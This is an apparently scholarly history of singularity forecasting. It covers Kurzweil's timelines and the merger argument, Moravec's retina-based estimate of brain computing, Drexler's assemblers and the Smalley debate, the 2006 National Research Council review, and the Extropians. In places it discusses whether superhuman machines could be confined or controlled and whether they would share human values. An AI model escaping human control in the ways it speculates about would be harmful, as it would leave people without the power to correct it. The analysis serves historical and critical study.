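Kurzweil agreed that powerful hardware without the right software would be only "an extremely fast calculator". By 2001 he had come to expect researchers to find that software by studying the brain. Brain scanners were improving exponentially too, and scientists already had mathematical models of several dozen brain regions. He thought they would understand all the regions within a few decades and could then build the brain's methods into machines.

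To show that the task was manageable, he estimated the size of the brain's design. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but so much of it is repetition that he thought it would compress to about 23 million bytes, a small fraction of the size of Microsoft Word. The finished brain is far more complex than its design because the genome specifies a partly random wiring process, and experience then strengthens some connections and eliminates others.

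The calculation is a good reply to anyone who thinks the brain's design is too large for people ever to handle. It is a weaker reason to expect people to work out the design soon, because even a short description can take a long time to find. The genome also works only inside a living cell, whose chemistry those 23 million bytes do not describe.

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted that researchers would have effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By the end of that decade, computers would pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange written messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Singularity would follow in about 2045.

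Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean people multiplying their own intelligence by merging with machines, which is a later event than the one Vinge meant. He thinks a machine able to pass the Turing test would already be far better than the best people in most fields. So in Vinge's sense, Kurzweil was predicting a singularity for about 2029, just inside the period Vinge gave in 1993.

### Why people would join the machines

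Kurzweil's 1990 book ended with machines equal to people. By 2001 he expected a further step, in which people would put machines inside their own heads. Billions of robots the size of blood cells, which he called nanobots, would travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate with its neurons. A brain has about a hundred trillion connections, and he expected nanobots to multiply that number by a million. Doctors had already begun implanting devices in people's heads to treat deafness and Parkinson's disease.

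Most of the optimism in Kurzweil's later books depends on people merging with machines. Good had hoped that a superhuman machine would be docile, and Vinge had doubted that anyone could confine or control one. Both were asking what superhuman minds would do to people. Kurzweil replied that those minds would be people, since "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". If he is right, the question seems to disappear, because there would be no separate group of machines to fear or to take people's jobs and place in history.

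The reply depends on what the enlarged mind would want. Kurzweil expected the biological part to stay much the same while the machine part at least doubled in power every year. By the end of the century, he wrote, the nonbiological part would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided human mind. Nearly all the thinking would then happen in the machine. If engineers can make machine intelligence share human aims, a separate machine could be safe too, and the merger is not what protects people. It is hard to see how connecting the machine to a brain would solve the problem if they can't.

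Kurzweil could answer that the growth would be gradual. A person changes a great deal between the ages of five and fifty but usually keeps some attachments, and an enhanced person might choose each addition and reject any that felt alien. This is a reasonable hope for the early stages, but Vinge's worry about immortal minds that outgrow their former selves applies to the later ones.

Enhanced people who kept their human motives could still be dangerous, because people often harm one another. Kurzweil acknowledged this when he described the Singularity as "neither utopian nor dystopian" and wrote that it would amplify people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations as well as their creativity. The merger might remove a conflict between people and machines but leave conflicts between enhanced people, who would have much more powerful weapons.

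It also makes the hope of a good outcome depend on convergence. The argument of the 1990 book hardly depended on nanotechnology, but people cannot merge with machines without nanobots or some equally intimate connection. If AI advanced quickly while nanotechnology stalled, superhuman machines would arrive as separate minds, and Kurzweil's reason for not fearing them would not yet apply. By 2005 he was predicting rapid change, convergence and a probably good outcome.

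### The people who stay as they are

Kurzweil said in 2001 that people who refused enhancement would hardly notice the Singularity, except that machine intelligence would appear to them as "transcendent servants" that met all their material and emotional needs. Meeting those needs, he said, would take only a tiny fraction of the new civilization's intelligence.

The 2005 book tests this idea in a dialogue. Molly, a woman living in 2004, suspects that her devoted machine companion from 2048 means to keep her as a revered pet. Kurzweil, speaking as himself, tells her that keeping her biological would use few resources, because the whole biosphere contains less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system. When he adds that superhuman minds would preserve people as people try to preserve the rain forest, Molly answers that this is what she was afraid of.

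Molly makes the stronger argument, because even if kindness demands little of the new minds, they still need a reason to be kind. Kurzweil expected them to respect their biological heritage, but that too depends on their values. He also changed his standard for a good outcome. In 1990 he hoped that people would adapt, find work and live in open societies. In the later books, unenhanced people are safe and comfortable but no longer decide very much.

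### Whether the person survives

The philosopher John Searle raised a different objection to the idea of joining the machines, in a review of Kurzweil's 1999 book in The New York Review of Books. That book also discusses uploading, and Searle read it as saying that people and machines would not conflict because people would become machines. He asked what would happen if someone moved to better hardware and left the old body alive. He thought Kurzweil recognized this puzzle but ignored a harder one. If a person makes a thousand copies of themselves, it is unclear which of them can vote, own the house or still be married.

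Kurzweil's 2001 account of identity gives part of an answer. Because the particles in a body change constantly, he thought a person must be a pattern that persists, like the shape water makes as it flows past a rock in a stream. This supports gradual replacement, where only one pattern exists at any time. It does not settle the case of copies, because we ordinarily think a person can't be in many places at once, as a pattern can.

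Searle's main objection was that a computer simulation of a brain would not be conscious, for the same reason that a simulation of digestion cannot digest a pizza. Kurzweil had replied to arguments of this kind by pointing to implants that already do the work of nerve tissue and asking what would prevent doctors from replacing the whole brain bit by bit. Searle accepted that some artificial device might reproduce the brain's power to cause consciousness, but he said that this meant giving up Kurzweil's thesis that only the computation matters.

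The analogy with digestion is not decisive, because simulating some activities, such as calculation, is the same as doing them. Philosophers still disagree about whether consciousness is more like calculating or digesting. Searle granted, for the sake of argument, everything that Kurzweil had forecast about the power of machines, so his objection applies to the claim that the outcome would be benign, not to the claim about speed. If he is right, people who moved into computers would die, and the programs that replaced them would feel nothing while reporting that all was well.

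Searle also found the book loose, as the 1990 reviewer had found its predecessor. He said that readers would not learn from it how computers work, and that it presented a theory as established when it was not. One example was Kurzweil's version of the Church–Turing thesis, a basic idea in the theory of computation. Kurzweil had stated it as the claim that algorithms can solve every problem that humans can solve. The actual thesis is that a simple kind of computer, the Turing machine, can solve any problem that has an algorithmic solution. It does not imply that human thought is algorithmic, which Kurzweil needed to prove.

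### How much people would direct

In 2001 Kurzweil still believed that change would come in small steps. Human-level machines would result from thousands of ordinary improvements, each "conservative, not radical" and each just the next version of some company's product. He had once taken this as a sign that people would stay in charge, but now he used it to argue that nobody could stop the process.

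Kurzweil agreed with Bill Joy that the dangers were real, but he did not think development could be halted. He compared ethical debates to stones in a stream, with the water running around them. He argued that a company that gave up building more powerful computers would go out of business, and that society would not abandon research that might cure cancer just because terrorists could misuse the same knowledge.

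The argument about companies resembles Vinge's argument against bans, and it fails in the same case, when a rule binds all the competitors. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people direct the process, because in this account each firm chooses its own next product but nobody chooses where the products lead. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical text, says that Kurzweil offers the law as proof that the Singularity is "not just likely but inevitable". If the process is inevitable, people can only prepare for it and perhaps influence the details, a much smaller role than the 1990 book gave them.

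### What the 2024 book kept and changed

*The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps both main dates, 2029 for the Turing test and 2045 for the Singularity. Kurzweil notes that forecasters on Metaculus had at one point moved their estimate to 2026, which put him among the more cautious. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as expecting the merger to multiply human intelligence a billionfold by 2045, while the 2024 book puts the increase only in the millions. He still expects the change to turn out well, and says AI will become "an extension of ourselves" rather than a competitor.

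His account of how AI improves has changed more. In 1990 he expected no sudden breakthroughs, but in 2024 he wrote that they "seem to occur suddenly" and with little warning, even to experts. For example, in October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that describing the content of an image was one of the hardest things a machine could do, and he thought success was at least two decades away. The next month, Google showed a system that could do it.

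Kurzweil explains the surprise by comparing two ways of building AI. In the older one, programmers wrote explicit rules. Each new rule could interact with every combination of the existing ones, and the number of combinations grows very fast, from 31 with five rules to 1,023 with ten. Eventually each correction caused more errors than it removed.

The other way was to train networks of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, on large numbers of examples. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early network, told Kurzweil in 1964 that stacking many layers of units might overcome its weaknesses, but nobody had enough computing power or data to make that work. Between 1969 and 2016, the amount of computing a dollar buys grew about 2.8 billion-fold. Once computing was cheap enough, networks with many layers quickly succeeded at one task after another.

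If this account is right, the 1990 book correctly expected cheap computing to drive progress but was wrong that the progress would feel steady. Hardware improved smoothly, but ability rose abruptly when the hardware passed the level that a method needed. The account also gives a much smaller role to brain scanning, which Kurzweil had expected to supply the software. Researchers devised the basic method before they knew in detail how the brain's networks are organized.

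Kurzweil also writes more openly about failure. He expects automation to hurt many workers before its benefits reach them, and says that if people do not meet the challenges of the next two decades, "our very survival is in question". He also sets out the order of events more clearly, and this order weakens the argument from merger. He expects machines to reach human level by 2029 and go well beyond it in many fields. Superhuman AI then helps engineers design the connections between brains and computers, which people begin to use during the 2030s. Unenhanced people would therefore live alongside superhuman machines for some years, and would rely on those machines to help design the devices that went into their brains.

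## Moravec and Drexler: robots, molecular machines and why they were expected to arrive together

Kurzweil's later optimism depended on robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries. The argument that engineers could build such robots came mainly from Drexler. Moravec had predicted when machine intelligence would arrive by comparing the human eye with computer vision programs. Together they supplied most of the technical argument for expecting AI, robotics and nanotechnology within the same few decades.

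### Measuring the brain by the eye

In the early 1970s Moravec was a student trying to make a computer judge distance from pairs of images. His laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do this in real time, so he concluded that the work of a whole nervous system was even further out of reach. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that this conclusion was heresy. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

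In 1974 Moravec first estimated the brain's computing power at about a trillion operations per second, by comparing its switching operations with a computer's. The computers in AI laboratories performed about a million. But the price of a transistor had fallen from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970, and Intel now sold a whole computer on a chip. Moravec thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million of these chips within ten years, for a few billion dollars. He later moved the date back, mainly because he expected less money. When no such project appeared, he predicted about twenty years, assuming the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories, and by the mid-1980s he no longer counted on any special effort.

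For *Mind Children* he changed the method. The retina, at the back of the eye, does some processing of its own before it passes signals to the brain. Its layers of nerve cells detect edges and motion, and researchers had written computer programs that do the same. Moravec could therefore ask how much computing it takes to do the retina's job, without knowing what every cell contributes. The calculation has three steps:

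1. Matching the retina's edge and motion detection at the retina's speed takes about a billion (10⁹) operations per second. In his essay *The Universal Robot*, Moravec equated this with one Cray 2, then among the world's leading supercomputers.
2. Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons, using a factor of about 10,000. The whole brain then needs 10⁹ × 10⁴ = 10¹³ operations per second, or ten thousand Crays.
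3. If the price of computing falls a hundredfold each decade, as the price of transistors had, a ten-thousandfold gap closes in two decades. Counting from 1988, a supercomputer matches the brain in 2008. Another ten-thousandfold fall, from $10 million to $1,000, takes until 2028.

These dates match those in the book. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have the necessary power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030.

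The second step is the least certain. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on nanotechnology, made a similar calculation in *Brain limits*. He put the retina at about 100 million nerve cells and the brain at between 10 billion and a trillion, so the brain could have from 100 to 10,000 times as many cells. Moravec had used the top of that range. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This gave a factor of 100,000 and raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ operations per second.

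If the brain is 100 times as large as the retina, matching it takes 10¹¹ operations per second, and if it is 100,000 times as large, 10¹⁴. This thousandfold difference moves the date by only 15 years if computing power grows a hundredfold per decade. Moravec revised his own estimate but still expected a sufficiently powerful personal computer by about 2030, because the price of computing had fallen faster in the 1990s than he had assumed.

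The method is reasonable enough that a later report on the brain's computing power, published by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes it as one of four ways to make such an estimate, under the name "functional method". It assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful work per neuron, or per cubic millimetre, as the retina does. Nobody knows whether that is true. One reason for doubt is that the retina does much the same job throughout life, while other parts of the brain keep changing as a person learns.

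No estimate of this kind can settle the argument with McCarthy, because a computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program. Moravec expected that more powerful machines would let researchers evolve the algorithms, and his own field gave him some support. Robotics computers stayed at about a million operations per second until around 1990, because laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. By the middle of the decade they were about a hundred times more powerful, and robots began to do things that had long been out of reach, such as driving long distances at speed. This is evidence that a lack of computing power had held back robot vision, though programmers were also improving their methods in those years.

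By the early 2000s several supercomputers exceeded ten trillion operations per second, earlier than *Mind Children* had predicted, but none was available for robotics. In 2004 Moravec's company was building vehicles that steered by sight using about a billion operations per second, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy.

### Robots as descendants

Moravec wanted to build robot intelligence from the bottom up, starting with the abilities of simple animals rather than with reasoning. In *The Universal Robot* he argued that abstract thinking, of the kind people use in chess, may be less than 100,000 years old, and that people are not very good at it in absolute terms but had no competition until computers came along. Seeing and moving are much older skills, so evolution has had far longer to refine them.

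In 1993 the best robots cost as much as houses, and their computers were just powerful enough to simulate an insect's nervous system. Moravec wrote in *The Age of Robots* that they were profitable in only a few jobs, such as spot-welding cars and assembling electronics. He expected this to change in about a decade with a mass-produced "universal robot", which could run different programs for different physical tasks, as a personal computer does for different data-processing tasks. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, from 1995, he described four generations of such robots, each lasting about ten years, and predicted that they would surpass people in mind and body around 2045. His timeline left some 35 years between the first computer to match the brain and the robots that surpassed people, which allowed much more time for developing software than Vinge's forecast did.

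Moravec expected robots to surpass humans, and to spread beyond Earth once they turned to improving and reproducing themselves. In *Mind Children*, he wrote that a world of self-improving, thinking machines would be as different from the living world as the living world is from the lifeless chemistry before it. He called this world "postbiological" and welcomed it. Rasmus, reviewing the book for the website Street Tech, highlighted Moravec's assurance that what awaits people "is not oblivion". In a description of the book on the Social Science Research Council's website, the writer contrasts Moravec with people who warn of a robot takeover, and calls the future he imagines "wonderful".

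Moravec thought of a person as an uneasy partnership between genes and a mind. Genes usually survive a person's death, shuffled into new combinations in children and other relatives, but most of what the mind has learned is lost. Moravec cared most about the mind, and by that standard a machine that inherited our knowledge and ways of thinking would be a better heir than a child who inherited only our genes. He therefore called such machines our "mind children".

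Moravec thought the outcome would be good for the machines, for the culture they would carry on, and for people who uploaded their minds and went with them. He had less to offer people who stayed biological. *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* describes the sequel as suggesting arrangements for "a comfortable human existence in a fully automated economy". People would in effect live on a pension, dependent on machines that could run without them.

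The comparison with children overlooks one reason parents can be content to see their children surpass them, which is that they expect the children to care about them and share much of what they value. Moravec wrote that a mind hoping to live forever must keep adapting from the inside. A mind that rewrites itself for centuries might keep nothing of its human inheritance, and it is then hard to see why anyone should regard it as family. People who accept his view must also accept the end of human control, and possibly of humanity, in return for a benefit that goes largely to others.

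### Drexler's assembler

Drexler began by observing that the same atoms can be cheap or precious depending on their arrangement, as with coal and diamond. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2023), a reissue of the 1986 book, divides technology into two styles. Bulk technology, from chipped flint to silicon chips, handles atoms in huge numbers at once. Molecular technology would handle them individually, with control and precision.

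Drexler's best evidence for programmable molecular machines was that cells already contain them. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, links small molecules called amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA. Such machines therefore do not violate any law of nature. But ribosomes make only chains of amino acids, so they are weaker evidence for the machines Drexler wanted, which could make almost anything.

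He proposed to get there in stages. Genetic engineers could already write DNA and have bacteria turn it into proteins. Next, biochemists would design new proteins to serve as motors, bearings and small robot arms. Proteins fail when they dry out or get hot, so engineers would use them only as the first set of tools. One such tool might add carbon atoms layer by layer to make a diamond fibre. Engineers would use the protein tools to build later machines from tougher materials like this, much as people have used hands of flesh to make tools of steel.

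The immediate obstacle was protein folding. A protein does its job only when its chain folds into the right shape, and in 1986 the best programs could not predict how a long natural chain would fold. Drexler replied that engineers did not need to solve this problem, because they could choose chains that fold predictably, whereas natural proteins had not evolved to do so. This was a good distinction, and biochemists had already designed some short chains this way. Drexler did not give a date for the assembler, though he quoted a biochemist at Genentech who thought that designing enzymes from scratch might take less than ten or fifteen years.

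*Nanosystems* (1992) moved from proteins to the mature technology. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and react when they happen to collide in the right way. Drexler's central idea was positional chemistry, in which a machine carries a reactive molecule to a chosen place and holds it there while it bonds. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) illustrates one such step. A tool pushes a reactive carbon group into a strained bond on the workpiece, twists by 90 degrees to break one of its two bonds to the group, then pulls away to break the other, leaving the carbon behind. Drexler calculated that a machine could perform about a million such steps each second with very few errors, because molecules kept apart can't react in unwanted ways.

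*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) puts the smallest machine in Drexler's book at about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, which is modest by the standards of living things. Drexler also described a desktop factory that would take in a solution of small organic molecules, sort them, and join them into larger and larger parts over ten stages. It would make about a kilogram of product an hour, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Smaller machines would do the early stages because they can move faster. A moving part shrunk a millionfold can repeat its motion about a million times as often, so each kilogram of machinery produces about a million times as much.

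### One copy every thousand seconds

The economic case depended on self-copying. In a passage from the 1986 book reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler estimated that an assembler with its own simple computer would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but he allowed a billion to be safe. Placing a million atoms per second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions.

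At 1,000 seconds per copy, ten hours allows 36 rounds of copying. An assembler working alone would make 36 copies in that time, but if every copy also starts copying, the number of assemblers doubles each round and reaches 2³⁶, or about 69 billion.

These machines would still be almost invisible. If their atoms are mostly carbon, a billion-atom assembler weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and 69 billion of them weigh about 1.4 milligrams. After 66 doublings, or a little over 18 hours, they would weigh a tonne. After 138 doublings, or about 38 hours, they would outweigh the Earth. But the chemicals in a bottle would run out first. Lack of food also limits the growth of bacteria, which double just as fast.

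The arithmetic does show that only the first assembler has to be expensive. Ordinary factories are costly because people have to build each one. If a factory could build another factory out of cheap chemicals, the price of its products would fall towards the cost of raw materials and energy, plus whatever the owner of the design charged. Most manufactured goods would become very cheap, but land and anything else that people value for its scarcity would not.

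The medical predictions were bolder. In his foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked forward to devices that would travel along capillaries, enter living cells and repair them, so that doctors could cure disease and reverse ageing. Drexler reasoned that illness and ageing result from wrongly arranged molecules, and that machines able to rearrange molecules could correct them. But a repair machine would also need a description of a healthy cell, which an assembler does not supply, and it would have to distinguish damage from normal variation in trillions of cells.

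### Runaway replicators and hostile states

In the 1986 book, Drexler devoted a chapter called "Engines of Destruction" to the dangers. Baum quotes his warning there that self-copying assemblers and machine intelligence both "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth". One threat was an accident in which a replicator that could live on ordinary organic matter outcompeted natural bacteria and consumed the biosphere, an outcome that became known as "grey goo". Evolution has given living things no defence against machines made of tougher materials than their own.

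The other threat was deliberate misuse. A state with assemblers could quickly produce huge numbers of weapons, including replicators designed to spread like a disease. It could also watch its citizens more closely than any earlier government, and do without their labour. Drexler later explored international competition with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. In a scenario in the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, Japan leads in molecular manufacturing while Europe and the United States race to catch up, and some of the military programmes are secret. Strategists on all sides simulate a war and are shaken because they keep finding new ways for a power with better technology to win.

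Drexler thought that competition between countries made molecular manufacturing inevitable, much as Vinge later argued about automation. He therefore wanted people to prepare for it, whereas Bill Joy later concluded that they should stop the research. He and Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to help society think through the technology in advance. In *Engines of Creation* he suggested that researchers develop the first assemblers in sealed laboratories and release only versions that could not replicate freely. Cooperating democracies would try to stay ahead and use their lead to build "active shields", automated defences that would seek out and attack dangerous replicators as an immune system attacks germs.

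Drexler's proposal is more careful than its reputation suggests, but it would be hard to carry out. Somebody must build a shield before anyone else builds the weapon, and must test it without releasing the thing it is meant to stop. The leading countries must also be strong enough to protect everyone without using that strength to dominate them. Drexler's case for racing ahead makes this restraint harder, because a country that fears losing its lead has a reason to skip the precautions. Vinge, who doubted that confinement could control superhuman machines, would not have trusted sealed laboratories to contain everything designed in them.

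In 1986 Drexler described an assembler that would float in a bottle of chemicals and copy itself. By 2003 he was describing desktop factories with conveyors and fixed machinery, and he said they would contain no roaming, replicating robots. This design greatly reduces the risk of an accident because the machinery can't escape into the wild, but it doesn't reduce the risk of misuse, since a government or a terrorist could use the same factory to make weapons.

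### How each technology was supposed to speed up the others

Moravec's *Book Review* (1986) assessed Drexler's *Engines of Creation* for *Technology Review* two years before *Mind Children* came out, so Moravec knew Drexler's proposals before he published his own book. The two men's proposals fit together because progress on each would help advance the other.

The loop starts with cheaper computers, which make AI possible. AI then helps design what assemblers will build. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, too many for any team of engineers to decide where each should go. Once machines can build almost anything, the supply of designs limits production, so Drexler expected automated engineering to do much of the design work. It could also speed up development of the first assembler by helping biochemists design proteins.

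Assemblers would in turn help AI by building much smaller and faster computers than chipmakers could. Minsky imagined intelligent machines made from trillions of tiny processors working in parallel. Molecular instruments could also examine a brain in enough detail for engineers to copy its methods, even if nobody fully understood them. Robots would complete the loop by turning designs into goods and more robots. Drexler hardly separated this last step from nanotechnology, because an assembler is itself a robot arm with a computer attached.

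| Link | Drexler | Moravec |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computers make AI possible | Yes | Yes, and the source of his dates |
| AI designs molecular machines | Yes, through automated engineering | Not part of his timetable |
| Molecular machines build faster computers | Yes | Not required: he extended the existing price trend |
| Molecular machines examine brains | Yes | He discussed uploading but did not base his dates on it |
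| Robots make goods and more robots | Yes, at the scale of molecules | Yes, mainly at ordinary size |

Vinge's argument for the Singularity required only the first link, and he came to believe that assemblers could never exist without the second. Kurzweil's 1990 book covers little beyond the first link, but by 2005 he had adopted the whole loop.

Each link is plausible, but together they do not show that the technologies would arrive at the same time, because the help can go mostly in one direction. Moravec's forecast for AI would have been the same if nobody had proposed an assembler, since ordinary chips were improving fast enough, but assemblers may well need AI. In that case AI comes first, and the delay before assemblers depends on how much of the remaining work is design, which a fast machine could finish quickly, and how much is laboratory experiment, which it could not. The loop gives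 a reason to expect one success to hasten the next, but no way to estimate by how many years.

The loop also depends on assemblers being possible, and in 2001 a Nobel prizewinner argued that they were not.

### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. He was a leading advocate of government funding for nanotechnology, and he said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had got him started in the field. But in *Scientific American* in September 2001 he argued that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", as the Foresight Institute quotes him.

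His first objection, the "fat fingers" problem, was that a machine controlling a reaction would have to hold several atoms at once in a space about a nanometre across. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, so there would not be room for enough fingers. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom would often bond to the finger holding it and stay stuck.

Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published it that December with three further letters. He said he had never proposed fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes build complex molecules without fingers, he argued, so a machine could too.

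Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he objected that enzymes work in water and can't make anything that is unstable in it. Biology has never produced a crystal of silicon, or steel, or most of the other materials of modern technology. If Drexler had in mind a chemistry that worked without water and was as selective as an enzyme's, Smalley wrote, it had "eluded us for centuries".

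Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without water, and machines would add control over where each reaction happens. If bringing two molecules together in a certain way gave the wrong product, the designer would choose different molecules or a different angle, or make something else.

In his last letter, Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together will usually produce some reaction other than the one you want, just as pushing two people together doesn't make them fall in love. As the molecules react, all their atoms shift at once, and a robot arm controls only a few of those movements. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably in Drexler's machines would be "a very, very short list". He also told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Before a talk to about 700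 schoolchildren near Houston, he had read thirty of their essays on nanotechnology, and nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible.

Smalley's argument about fingers does not refute the design Drexler actually proposed. His argument about water is also too strong, because the inability of living things to make steel is little evidence of what other chemistry can do. His point about the short list is much stronger, because an assembler that is supposed to build nearly anything, including itself, needs a large set of reliable reactions. Drexler had calculations for some of them but had not demonstrated a working set. He wrote that *Nanosystems* had withstood a decade of scrutiny. He was right that nobody had refuted it, as The New Atlantis (2004) also observed in his defence, but that may be because few people had tried to build the design.

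Kurzweil sided with Drexler in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003). He thought Smalley's denials would misdirect research, and he predicted that molecular assembly, whose basic parts nobody had yet built, would be helping to end poverty and disease by the 2020s.

### The 2006 review

Two days after the date of the magazine, a new American law on nanotechnology took effect. It required a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could work as a way of manufacturing. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, carried out the study. Self-assembly means that parts come together by themselves, as proteins do when they form a virus, so Congress's question had little to do with Drexler's proposal, but the committee decided to consider his kind of manufacturing as well.

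*Molecular Self-Assembly*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2006 review, found that self-assembly works for materials and simple devices. It becomes unreliable for complicated ones because it has no way to correct mistakes. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a device with a million parts comes out perfect about 37% of the time, and a device with ten million parts about once in 22,000 attempts. Making complex products therefore requires some way to guide the parts or remove the bad ones, as living cells and factories do.

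Drexler's machines would supply that guidance, and the committee took them seriously. It noted that experimenters had already used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can sense and move single atoms, to carry out every step of a simple chemical reaction. In 2004 Australian researchers placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. These results count against Smalley's claim that a machine can't direct chemistry at this scale. They also show how much work remained, because each experiment was slow and difficult and used a specially prepared surface.

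The committee declined to decide the main question. It said that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but few experiments had tested the key ideas. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket, which was right decades before anyone could act on it, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of such machines. It recommended funding experiments that would link the theory to laboratory work.

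Drexler's supporters could accept this. The Foresight Institute ran the headline *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. Drexler later described the recommendations as favourable in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*. They favoured doing the research but did not endorse its conclusions. The review did not support Smalley's verdict of impossibility either.

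The committee's finding is more damaging to the idea that the three technologies would arrive together than to Drexler's chemistry. Moravec could plot the price of computing over several decades and extend the line, but nobody had an assembler whose performance they could plot. The closest the review comes to such a trend is an estimate for lithography, which prints circuits on chips. If the smallest features on chips kept halving every five years, they would reach the size of atoms in about 40 years, around 2046. Even then, manufacturers would only have a way to pattern surfaces, which is much less than a machine that builds three-dimensional objects and copies itself.

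Drexler's later essay also changes the order of events. He argues that AI has removed an obstacle to molecular engineering, and cites a 2024 program that models and designs proteins together with other molecules. Protein design was the first stage of his 1986 plan, when the best programs could not predict how a long protein would fold. If he is right, AI has begun to help develop molecular machines. That AI ran on ordinary chips, made without assemblers.

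## The Extropians: optimism as a principle of action

Moravec gave the keynote speech at the first Extropian conference in 1994, and Drexler gave it at the third in 1997. Moravec's *Mind Children* and Drexler's *Engines of Creation* were both on the Extropians' list of ten basic books. The Extropians took many of their technical expectations from Moravec and Drexler. They also made optimism one of their five principles and meant it as something to practise.

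### A few hundred people and a mailing list

Max More was born Max O'Connor and grew up in Bristol. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story in the British newspaper The Observer, reported that as an Oxford student he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American organization that freezes people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. He said he chose his new surname because his goal was "always to improve, never to be static" (quoted in Hughes, 2002, *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*). T.O. Morrow was the pen name of Tom W. Bell, who later became a law professor.

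*Extropy* ran to 17 issues between 1988 and 1996. Besides uploading and nanotechnology, it covered neural networks, electronic cash, privately produced law and wormholes. More and Bell founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, according to Hughes, and the magazine's ninth issue announced the launch. Three years later its office was a room upstairs in More's apartment, and More admitted to McClellan that the institute was barely getting by.

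The first conference, Extro 1, met at a hotel in Sunnyvale, California, on 30 April and 1 May 1994. Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* dates the opening to 20 April, but this must be a misprint, because Whitaker (1994), in *(Fwd) PARTY*, was still inviting people on 29 April to a party the night before the conference opened. Moravec spoke about robots. Other speakers covered the hormones involved in ageing, the mathematics of cryonics and the case for competing legal systems, and a panel discussed how to keep the movement's ideas from becoming dogma.

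In March 1995 McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people who followed the mailing list. Hughes wrote that the list attracted thousands of subscribers over its first decade, and that most people who considered themselves Extropians had never met another one. In an early 2002 poll that he cites, more than 80% of respondents were men and more than half were under 30.

### The five principles

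More published the first Extropian Principles in the magazine's sixth issue and kept revising them. The Lifeboat Foundation has reprinted part of version 2.01, from August 1992. In Walker (2000), in *v2.5 vs v3.0*, a list member copied out version 2.5, the 1993 text, which has these five principles:

- Boundless expansion means seeking more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and the removal of political, cultural, biological and psychological limits, then spreading into the universe.
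- Self-transformation means continual moral, intellectual and physical improvement, which includes altering one's own body and brain.
- Dynamic optimism means using positive expectations to drive action, while avoiding "both blind faith and stagnant pessimism".
- Intelligent technology means using science to overcome limits that people call natural.
- Spontaneous order means relying on decentralized, voluntary cooperation.

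Munafo's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* records that members remembered the principles by their initials, which spell "BEST DO IT SO". In the 1992 version, technology and spontaneous order came third and fourth, ahead of optimism. The 1992 goals of "personal power" and "infinite existence" became effectiveness and "advancing without end" in the 1993 text.

More put his predictions in a commentary, not in the five principles themselves. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) expected AI, nanotechnology, genetic engineering, brain–computer links and several other technologies to transform life within years or decades. He was more guarded about the Singularity, which he wrote was coming "in the eyes of some of us", and Extropians did not have to expect one.

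### What More meant by dynamic optimism

Sources disagree about when More published his essay "Dynamic Optimism", but the best date is the winter of 1991–92. The contents list on Reboil puts the essay in the eighth issue, which came out that winter according to *Wanted: Extropia Article* (1998). More also told another subscriber to the list that it was in the eighth issue, but a few months later, in a May 1997 message to the list titled *New Dynamic Optimism essay*, he dated it to 1990 and the sixth issue. He may have confused it with the first Extropian Principles, which appeared in the sixth issue in the summer of 1990. The introduction to *Ben Goertzel Interviews Max More* (2010) dates the essay to 1992.

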